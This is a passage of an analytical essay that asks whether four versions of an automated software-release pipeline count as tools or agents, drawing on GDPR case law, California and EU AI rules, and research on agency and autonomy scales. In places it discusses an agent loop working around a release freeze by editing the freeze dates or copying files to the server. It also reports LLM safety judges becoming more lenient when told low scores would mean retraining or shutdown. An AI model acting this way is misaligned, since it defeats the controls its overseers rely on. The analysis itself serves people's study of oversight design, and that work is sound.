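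The question arose under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions exist for some contracts, decisions that EU or national law authorises, and explicit consent.

SCHUFA's argument is appealing because a score doesn't itself determine whether someone gets a loan. The bank can consider other information before deciding whether to lend, so the score is only preparation for the bank's decision.

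The court rejected this for cases in which the bank "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated, and nobody disputed that it was profiling, the GDPR's term for using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

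The court also reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the work was divided between two companies. An applicant can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but only from whoever makes it. If the bank alone had made the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank, which usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it would have no duty to answer.

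In Version B, the model call returns a number, as SCHUFA did, and the comparison and the release job act on it, as the bank did. Someone defending B as a tool would make SCHUFA's argument that the model only supplies information and a rule the team wrote makes the decision.

The court next considered how strongly the second party relies on the score. The bank could have ignored a poor score, though it rarely did. B's release job must act on a score of 2. The case for treating the score as the decision is therefore stronger than in SCHUFA for scores of 3 or below. It is weaker for scores above 3, because a person looks at the change and can still release it. The same component therefore makes the decision for some changes and prepares it for others, depending on the score.

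The gap in responsibility can also appear. After a bad release, the maintainers of the release job can say that it correctly followed a score of 2, and the maintainers of the scoring prompt can say that they never released anything. In a small team these are the same people, so the gap hardly matters. It would matter more if an outside company supplied the scores and kept its prompt secret.

The analogy is limited because Article 22 protects people from automated decisions about them, and the court read "decision" broadly to make that protection work. A risk score for a code change evaluates code. Even if the release later raises a customer's bill, the score didn't assess that customer, and nobody has a right under Article 22 to contest it. The court also didn't discuss whether SCHUFA's formula was an agent. Its ruling supports the narrower point that calling an output preparation doesn't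 settle the matter when the next step nearly always follows it. The ruling would apply far more directly to a hiring pipeline with B's structure, in which a model scores applicants and a script rejects everyone below 5.

A later judgment deals with what people can demand once a score counts as a decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that explaining how the result would have changed with different personal data might help. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or authority has to weigh the competing interests. If the ruling applied to B, the team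 would have to explain why a particular change scored 3 instead of 4, which may be hard if it has only the number.

### How much human involvement is enough

These rules would be easy to escape if a click from any employee counted as review. In guidelines on automated decisions revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, when it found that Uber staff's involvement in deactivating several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

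California's privacy agency set a more detailed test in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which it completed in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's part counts as involvement only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

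An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency removed that part, so California's line differs from the one in SCHUFA. Consider a loan officer who understands the score, reads the rest of the file, is free to disagree, and follows the score 98 times out of 100. Under California's rules there is human involvement, so the lender isn't using automated decision-making technology. Under SCHUFA, the lender arguably draws strongly on the score, and the credit agency may have made an automated decision. If the officer just clicks "approve", both sets of rules would probably apply.

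California's rules also concern decisions about people. They define significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, so none of the four example versions would fall under them. Their definition of human involvement is still useful for judging C. If the person who approves C's proposals can't interpret a test report, or has no authority to reject a release, then on California's test the proposals haven't been reviewed, and C is effectively the same as D. How carefully people review in practice is a separate question, and any judgment of C has to assume that the approver actually reviews the proposals.

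### The verdict, and what counts as an effect

Under that assumption, B and D are agents because their outputs lead to a production release that nobody has examined. C is a tool, since its result is still a proposal even if the loop runs for fifty turns and opens a hundred files.

This needs a qualification, because proposals have effects too. In a hypothetical case from Invicti, a coding assistant looking for faults in a program files a critical report about a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The assistant changed no code, but its report took effect as soon as it reached the engineer. Version C can waste people's time in the same way, and its test runs cost money before anyone approves anything.

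So the view needs a rule for which effects count. One option is to count only significant effects, as OWASP does when it asks for approval of high-impact actions and as the GDPR does for decisions about people. A bot that labels issues is then a tool, because anyone can remove a wrong label, unless its "urgent" label triggers an alert that wakes someone up. The 1999 definition has no such threshold and would cover the labelling bot. Another option is to classify a component separately for each action, so that C is a tool with respect to deployment and an agent with respect to sending messages. This is more accurate, but awkward for a team that wants one classification per component.

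The check also has to come before the output takes effect. OWASP classes logging and rate limits as measures that limit the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. If B's team reads the log every morning, it can reverse a bad release within a day, but customers will have used the faulty version by then. A staged rollout, in which the release first goes to 1% of customers while people watch for errors, is a mixed case because only the first stage takes effect without review.

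Some practitioners think the emphasis on checks is a mistake. ReversingLabs, another security company, quotes Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, who argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on each run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a good argument against trying to approve everything a loop might do. It is weaker against approving a single deployment, because the reviewer can read the change by the time the request arrives, and it hardly applies to B, whose only possible actions are to release a change or wait. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth argues the opposite in the same article. He says that a model will sometimes be fooled, but that permissions determine what it can do after that, and those can be fixed.

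### Whether every scheduled job is an agent

Version A also changes production without review, since nobody reads a documentation change before it goes live. If unreviewed effects make B an agent, they seem to make A one too, along with the nightly backup, the job that renews security certificates and the script that deletes old logs. Most people would say that a definition that counts all of these as agents is mistaken.

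One reply is to accept the result. Under the wording of the 1999 Act, a fixed rule that acts without an individual's review is an electronic agent. There are also practical reasons to accept it. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, put new trading software into use but left old code on one of its servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system sent more than 4 million orders into the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The program used no language model, but it had the authority to send orders quickly without anyone checking them first. A team would find jobs of this kind by listing everything in its systems that can act unreviewed, rather than only its AI components.

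This reply makes the term "agent" much less informative. If a company runs sixty routine jobs each night and its policy requires a person to approve every agent's actions, somebody has to approve all sixty and will probably stop reading them within a week. If the company exempts routine jobs, it needs another test to identify them, which raises the original question again. The reply also puts A and B in the same class, although only B is vulnerable to prompt injection.

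The other reply narrows the definition so that an agent's output must both take effect without review and involve judgement that the agent's author didn't write down. A's author wrote down the whole rule, and can say what will happen to any change from its list of files. B's author set a threshold of 3 and wrote a prompt asking for a risk score, but didn't write down which changes deserve a 2 and which a 5. A and the backup job are then tools, and B and D remain agents, which is probably how most people would want to classify them.

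But it can be unclear whether a rule counts as "written down". A statistical formula might multiply five facts about a change by five weights and add up the results. The formula fits on one line, and anyone with a calculator can work out its answer beforehand, but nobody chose the weights, which came from fitting the formula to past data. The formula is a tool if the test is whether a person can work out the output from what is written, but an agent if the test is whether a person made the judgement that the rule expresses. Credit scores can come from formulas of this kind, so a team that used the first test would have to call such a score a tool's output even where it counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The legal rules generally don't include a test of judgement, so a score from rules that an employee wrote by hand can be an automated decision under Article 22, just as a language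 model's score can.

This reply also gives up some of what made the view attractive. Without the extra condition, people could classify a component by what happened to its output. Now they also have to know how it works. Suppose the team buys its risk scores from another company, which at first calculates them with handwritten rules and later switches to a language model. The scores still run from 1 to 10 and the threshold is still 3. The team's pipeline would change from a tool into an agent even though the team had changed nothing, and the team wouldn't know unless the supplier mentioned the switch.

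The narrower definition better explains what separates A from B, and it shows a team where to test for manipulated or mistaken scores. The broader definition is more useful for decisions about credentials, because A's release job has a key to the production system whether or not anyone calls it an agent. An attacker who can put a harmful script in the documentation folder can get that script released without manipulating any model.

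## The view that the line lies in pursuing a goal

An older view, from research on robots and software agents, classifies a component by whether its actions serve a goal, regardless of program structure or review. A component is an agent if it acts to bring something about and adjusts when its actions stop working, and a tool if it only carries out a rule, however much damage that rule can do.

Researchers never agreed on the details. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the dispute back to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 listed goal-directed initiative as one mark of even a weak kind of agency. They were already complaining that nobody had a definition everyone accepted.

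### Payroll programs and thermostats

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it senses later. The agenda can come from someone else, since designers build in the goals that software agents pursue. One textbook of the time defined an agent more broadly, as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this definition covers every program if input counts as sensing and output as acting.

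A payroll program has inputs and outputs, but it does not meet this definition because its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then does nothing until it is called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, because switching on the heater changes the temperature it reads next. Franklin and Graesser accept this odd result as a risk of proposing any definition, and they expect theirs to fail in borderline cases.

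Version A of the example pipeline resembles the payroll program. It reads a list of files, releases the change or waits, and then stops. What it releases doesn't affect the next list of files. Version B is similar, and its model call also fails another of Franklin and Graesser's requirements, that an agent doesn't need anyone else to feed it input or interpret its output. In C and D, the result of each tool call becomes part of the model's input on the next turn, so both loops arguably pass while a run lasts.

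A would also pass with a small addition. Suppose the pipeline measures the shop's error rate every minute after a release and restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 2%. Restoring the old version changes the error rate that the pipeline reads next, just as the heater changes the temperature. This automatic rollback is therefore an agent by the 1996 definition, even though it contains no model.

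### Changing what an action does

A stricter definition excludes both the thermostat and the rollback. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

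Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left.

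The experimenter also has to check why the mouse switched, by making its position independent of its choice and then changing the odds for the cheese again. If the mouse's choice still changes with the odds, the effects of the choice can't be the reason, because the choice no longer has any. The choice counts as an agent's decision only if it responds to the odds when it affects the mouse's position and stops responding when it doesn't.

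The thermostat fails because it responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its switch does. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room. The rollback script has the same limitation. If a release has changed the database format, restoring the old program may make the errors worse, and the script will restore it anyway.

To apply the test to the four versions, suppose the production server develops a fault, and every release now takes the shop's checkout offline for ten minutes. Version A keeps releasing documentation changes, and B keeps releasing anything that scores 3 or below, because there is no sign of the fault in the file locations or the text of a change. Both continue until a developer edits them or switches them off.

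In version D, the model may request a status check after the first release, receive the errors, and then request a rollback or stop deploying. It may also do none of this. If the run ends as soon as the deploy command succeeds, the model never receives the errors, and D continues just as B does.

Version C's run ends with a proposal, so C can't observe the release. But it can search past incident reports, and on Tuesday it might read Monday's report and advise waiting. Without access to the reports, it would probably keep recommending releases. On this view, A and B are tools, while C and D are agents only if information about the effects of releases reaches the model and changes its outputs, which neither the loop nor the credential guarantees.

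### When the adaptation happens

B does change course eventually, because someone notices the broken checkout and disables the release job. The team might also retrain the scoring model every month on releases that failed. In such cases, Kenton and colleagues ask whether the process that created a system counts as part of it. A thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if heaters cooled. Similarly, a policy a program has learned by trial and error generally isn't an agent once training has stopped, but the training process is.

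A loop can respond within a run, in minutes, with nobody present. A developer responds after seeing an alert or a complaint, and monthly retraining may come only after the pipeline has processed about 800 more changes. A team that says its pipeline "adapts" should specify which of these it means, because only adaptation within a run can produce actions that nobody has had a chance to consider.

A model can't observe the results of its output within a single call, but a prompt can describe them. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested the effect of such descriptions on three models that judged whether other models' answers were safe. Each judge rated the same 1,520 answers under four prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Another added that low scores would get the judged model retrained, a third that low scores would get it shut down permanently, and a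 fourth that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

The added sentences mostly made the judges more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of a set of subtly harmful answers that one judge marked as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that this prompt would make judges stricter. They interpret the leniency as a trained tendency to avoid conflict, not as reasoning about consequences.

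On that same set of answers, all three judges shifted less for the threat of permanent shutdown than for retraining. A judge that favoured the model under review could also be lenient under all three prompts, but it should react most to shutdown. The outputs therefore depended on the stated consequences but did not follow the pattern that either goal would predict. B's team should test a warning such as "low scores go straight to production" before relying on it to make the model more careful.

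### Which description predicts better

Kenton and colleagues' test requires someone to intervene in the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use only its recorded behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as if it had beliefs and desires is a strategy for predicting what it will do. A mechanical description maps inputs directly to outputs, while a goal-seeking description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

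P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + M)

where G is the probability that a weighted mixture of goal-seeking descriptions assigns to the observed behaviour, and M is the same for mechanical descriptions.

Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In one run, it went straight to the magenta balloon. G was e^−11.31 and M was e^−18.16, both tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely. G was about 940 times larger, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9%. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent. One that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it met a wall counted as devices, their term for systems that the mechanical description fits better.

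Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because a mechanical description of it is about as simple as a goal-based one. They also discuss the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to positions, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

B's model is in a similar position. The short description "it gives riskier changes higher scores" probably predicts most of its scores, so this method might well class the call as an agent, even though it has no tools and can't respond to a broken release. The line of code that compares the score with 3 is clearly a device.

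Kenton and colleagues object that the method relies only on what a system actually did, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that it can't work in very simple settings, such as a single yes-or-no decision, where the mechanical description is already as short as it can be. The result also depends on who is observing. A developer who has read A's rule can predict every release from the file locations, but a newcomer who has seen only the releases might predict them better by assuming that the pipeline is trying to avoid risk.

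### Where the boundary goes

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of relativity is unavoidable. The paper starts from a common account of agency with four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and that these choices together form a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing exactly that. An observer who wants to exclude such empty goals has to add a further principle.

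The condition about adjusting is hard to apply to version D, because the model's weights stay the same throughout a run and only the conversation grows. D adapts when the error messages arrive if adaptation means any change in output that results from a change in input. If adaptation requires a change in the underlying rule, D is no more adaptive than B, because it applies one fixed rule to a longer text.

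Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work, but Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion within their mathematical framework. One of their examples is a learning system in which one part selects actions and another estimates the rewards. A detailed model of the system contains two agents, while a coarser but equally accurate model contains one.

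Whether a pipeline is classed as a tool or an agent can depend on what is counted as part of the system. By the counterfactual test, B's model call is a tool, because it gives the same text much the same score however earlier releases turned out. The whole pipeline is also a tool, unless it includes something like monthly retraining. The pipeline together with its maintainers is an agent, since somebody will lower the threshold or switch the job off. In D, the classification can differ between a single model call and the loop around the calls. A single call can request a command but ends before the result arrives, so only the loop can correct a mistake.

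If the system includes its maintainers, every maintained pipeline is an agent, even version A, which stops being one when its last maintainer leaves. This boundary can't help a team decide which components need extra controls. It is more useful to include whatever runs between one human check and the next, because that part will act before anyone can step in.

### What happens when something gets in the way

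On this view, the agent loop matters because a later action can make up for an earlier failure. The loop's importance is hard to explain by counting possible sequences of steps. The α measure doesn't capture this ability to recover because it doesn't account for whether the steps serve a purpose. The code doesn't need an explicit loop, since two fixed workflows that trigger each other can produce the same kind of feedback.

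Whether a component pursues a goal is a poor guide to the damage it can do, though. Knight Capital's trading program caused damage without pursuing a goal. If a team required approval only for components with goals, B could keep releasing changes without approval.

The counterfactual is also hard to test. To see how D responds to harmful releases, the team has to make releases harmful, and nobody will do that to a working shop. Kenton and colleagues note that experiments can be easy to run in software simulations, so the team could use a copy of the system with a faulty release command. The team would need many runs because the outputs vary. Suppose it blocks the command in 50 runs and the loop never tries another route. The true rate of workarounds could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If the same block affected a week of 200 changes in production, that would mean up to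 about 12 workarounds.

A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret, because the loop may have been unable to find another route, or it may have had the ability and not used it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats only the use of an ability as evidence about goals, and reports that most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. A newer model in the same loop could behave differently, so a team would have to repeat the test after each upgrade.

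Defenders of the view can reply that it predicts which systems will look for a way around an obstacle, which a list of permissions doesn't. Suppose the team freezes releases for a week and the deploy command rejects every request. The release jobs in A and B fail, and nothing else happens. But D might be able to use its credential to change the file with the freeze dates, or use its shell tool to copy the new version straight to the server. A permissions list would show that both routes are open, but it would show the same for a fixed script with the same credential, even though the script would never take them.

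The harness affects the prediction too. The same model could work around the freeze in Anthropic's kit but not in Octopus Deploy's step, which ends at the first refusal.

Some small-scale evidence suggests that language models respond to obstacles in this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate a grid one move at a time. The model collected a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the target square, but in only 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. Most of the key-fetching therefore depended on whether the key helped, which is the kind of dependence the counterfactual test is meant to detect.

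The other 17% is a reason not to explain everything by goals. In a different grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the target slightly less often than when there was no key. The setting was also much simpler than a production system, because the prompt explained keys and doors and the model could see the whole grid. A loop in a real pipeline might miss an available workaround, or take a pointless and harmful action when no obstacle was in its way.

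D's team can learn from the test that the loop tends to look for other routes, but the loop's permissions determine whether it succeeds. If the team removes the loop's right to edit the freeze dates and blocks the shell's access to the server, those two routes stay closed whatever the model outputs.

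## The view that autonomy comes in degrees, with no single line

Version B is a tool if the line depends on who chooses the next step, and an agent if it depends on whether effects go unreviewed. Version C is an agent by the first test and a tool by the second. People who think autonomy comes in degrees aren't surprised by this, because the two tests measure different properties and a component can have more or less of each. A router can choose among three branches or three hundred, and a reviewer can read every change or one in ten. On this view, a team should rate a component on one or more scales and match the controls to the ratings, without settling whether the component is an agent.

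Car regulation already works partly this way, using an industry scale that rates driving automation from 0 to 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that organisations build for their own use, cites that scale as a sign that levels can support regulation. The scheme requires stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy.

### Four functions

The oldest of these scales is the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined in research on remotely operated undersea equipment. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

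In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a high or low degree, independently of the others. A smoke alarm, for example, automates the first two and leaves the rest to the people in the building, while a sprinkler system automates all four.

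The table below applies the model to the example pipeline. The rough scores show how much of a careful reviewer's work the pipeline takes over, from 1 (little) to 3 (nearly all). Each row assumes a change that that version of the pipeline would release or, for version C, propose for release.

| Version | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
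| A | 1 (file locations only) | 1 (one fixed comparison) | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 (the text of the change) | 2 (one risk score) | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 (code, tests, past incidents) | 3 | 2 (a person decides on a proposal) | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four versions score 3 in the last column because nobody types the release command in any of them. An ordinary release script acts as fully as D does, so the common description of agents as software that acts doesn't distinguish them from scripts. C's review gate lowers its score for selecting the decision but not its score for carrying it out.

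B scores lower than C on the first two functions and higher on the third, so neither is more automated overall unless someone assigns weights. With equal weights, B totals 9 and C 11. If the decision counts four times as much as each of the other functions, B totals 18 and C 17. A team that worries mostly about unseen releases might choose the second weighting, but the model doesn't require it.

Scales can also place designs that fall between the four versions. Suppose C deployed every proposal after ten minutes unless someone objected, which is level 6 on the older scale. This design might work much like C on a weekday afternoon, but it would work like D at three in the morning, when nobody is watching. The scale gives the design its own level, whereas a single line would only put it on one side or the other. But the level is 6 at both times of day, so it describes the design and not how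 much review takes place.

### Rating the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part.
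3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is blocked, for instance because it needs a password or permission for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues' running example keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, the agent finds the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and writes the report. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from an agent's capability. C and D fit this conclusion well, since they run the same loop with different permissions.

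They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it does large numbers of sums in the background unsupervised. Similarly, B's model can only return a number, but it may do so for hundreds of changes a month with no one involved.

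Assigning B a level is harder. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but an event starts the pipeline. If the team counts as the user, its members are observers when a change scores 3 or below and approvers when it scores higher. B as a whole seems to fit level 4, because it involves a person only in cases it rates as risky. C also fits level 4, because the loop investigates by itself and needs a person only for the deployment. The two versions get the same level even though B may release half the changes without anyone seeing them.

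Another difficulty is that the autonomy test Feng and colleagues propose measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability, while the definition concerns how much involvement the design requires. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The least involvement that reaches the threshold determines the level. Suppose the threshold is 95% and C's loop judges 96% of past changes correctly by itself. The test would put it at level 5, although in the actual pipeline every deployment waits for a person. If a weaker model reached only 90% alone and 97% with approvals, the test would put the same pipeline at level 4.

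### A profile with several ratings

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents on four dimensions, because a single level can't show that a component is independent in one respect and limited in another. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the capacity to affect the environment. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is roughly the range of tasks it can handle.

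The autonomy scale, adapted from the one for cars, runs from A.0 to A.5. B is probably at A.1, the level for systems that perform a single automated task. C matches A.3, where the system does most of the work but relies on a person for critical decisions. D would be at A.4 or A.5, depending on whether people still supervise it in unusual cases.

An agent's efficacy level depends on how much it can change, from nothing to nearly everything, and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated (so that its outputs have real effects only through people) or physical. An agent with constrained impact gets E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the importance of efficacy with two financial systems, one that can only recommend trades and one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

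C's environment is mediated, because a person has to approve each release. B's is hard to place because a production server isn't a tangible object, but the physical column is the nearest match, since B reaches the server without a person and the effects may be impossible to undo. If the impact of both B and C counts as constrained, because each can lead only to the release of a submitted change, B gets E.3 and C gets E.2. D's credential might permit a wider range of changes, which would make its impact intermediate and give it E.4.

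B is below C on autonomy but above it on efficacy. In discussing autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. B runs a workflow of that kind, so a team that followed the suggestion without checking efficacy would leave its releases largely unsupervised. They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools, so a team can't copy the ratings from a supplier's description of the model.

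### Forming plans and having permission

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agency (carrying out a plan) from autonomy (forming one). Its "workflow agents" and "autonomous agents" correspond roughly to Anthropic's workflows and agents, so B is a workflow agent, while C and D are autonomous agents, whatever their permissions.

Hassan and colleagues use these terms in a way that conflicts with Feng and colleagues. For Feng and colleagues, B has low agency and high autonomy, because its model has no tools but runs without supervision. For Hassan and colleagues, B has high agency and low autonomy, because it carries out a plan that someone else wrote. Hassan and colleagues also use "autonomy" to mean forming goals when they introduce their own six levels, but to mean forming the plan when they compare kinds of agent. C and D are autonomous only in the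 second sense, because they form plans but the team supplies the goal.

In *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, GitLab, which sells a platform for storing code and running pipelines, describes four levels of authority a team can give an agent. The agent can recommend an action; prepare something, such as a proposed code change, without applying it; execute an action after an authorised person approves; or execute actions by itself within a predefined scope and refer exceptions to people. GitLab stresses that the same agent can work at any of these levels.

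C is at the second level if the release job counts as separate from the loop, and at the third if it doesn't. B matches the fourth level, since it refers high-scoring changes to a person. However, B's scope is unusual because the model's own output determines which changes fall within it. A limit such as "documentation only" would hold even if the model were wrong, but if the model scores a dangerous change 2, that change falls within B's scope.

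### Why the ratings of B and C differ

None of these schemes was written with B and C in mind, so placing them takes some judgement. The likely results are:

| Scheme | What it rates | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 overall, 5 for low scores | Level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Independence from direction | A.1 | A.3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | Impact and environment | E.3 | E.2 |
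| Hassan and colleagues | Who forms the plan | Workflow agent | Autonomous agent |
| GitLab | What the team permits | Execute within boundaries | Prepare, or execute with approval |

C ranks higher when the scheme rates how the component works, and B usually ranks higher when it rates what the surrounding pipeline lets the output do. More precise levels wouldn't remove this disagreement. Rewriting B's scoring step as an agent loop would move B on the autonomy scale of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, even if what B may release stayed the same. Adding a review gate would move B on GitLab's scale, even if its model stayed the same.

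A level number therefore means little by itself. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, a person approves consequential actions, while at GitLab's fourth level an agent may act within its scope without approval. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* for its own engineers uses a different scale, where one person at level 4 manages several agents working in parallel. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) numbers its five levels from 0 to 4, so level 4 is the highest.

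The names of levels can be just as confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and measures, presents several scales together. "Consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of one scale and the user's role at level 3 of another. A supplier who calls a product a level 3 consultant has to say which scale that refers to and whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

### Degrees in the EU's AI Act

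European law also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may or may not adapt after deployment. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the levels as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and capabilities to operate without human intervention.

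The European Commission published draft guidelines on the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025) reported. The final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

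They require little independence for a system to count as autonomous. A system that needs a person to supply its input still has some independence if it generates an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. B's single model call meets this standard, as do the loops in C and D. Only systems designed to work solely under full manual control are too dependent on people to qualify.

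Version A also seems to meet the Act's autonomy requirement, because it releases documentation changes with nobody involved. But the Act excludes it because an AI system must be able to infer, and under recital 12 the definition shouldn't cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission links inference closely to autonomy, so someone could argue that A isn't autonomous in the Act's sense, but the exclusion applies either way. The Act therefore excludes A and includes C, even though only A can release software without a person.

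The exclusion has no sharp boundary. A formula whose weights are fitted to past data is a hard case here too, because the Commission counts learning from data as an AI technique but excludes some uses of long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression, along with systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the Commission's guidelines when they were published in February, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

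The guidelines are clearer about what happens after a model returns its output. They distinguish recommendations, which people evaluate, from decisions, which take effect without human intervention. They also state that a recommendation becomes a decision if something applies it automatically. So B's score of 2 would lead to a decision, while a score of 7 would inform a person's judgement. This is close to the court's reasoning about credit scores in SCHUFA, though here the distinction doesn't affect whether B is an AI system. The Commission says that AI systems "are not passive", because their outputs influence their surroundings, so C wouldn't count as a passive tool in this sense either.

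The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It advises providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they design human oversight. Whether the Act covers a system is therefore a yes-or-no question, and the degree of autonomy matters mainly afterwards, when providers choose safeguards.

### A credential is granted or withheld

A team that rates autonomy on a scale also needs yes-or-no answers. When D's loop sends a deployment request, the production server either accepts or rejects it, whatever D's level on the scale. If the team denies production keys to components at level 4 or above, it has drawn a line at level 4 and has to explain why the line isn't at level 3.

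The scale can even make the line easier to evade. A team that wants to keep B unsupervised could report its A.1 rating for autonomy and omit its E.3 rating for efficacy. The reported rating would be defensible and look like a measurement, although the choice of scale had largely determined the result.

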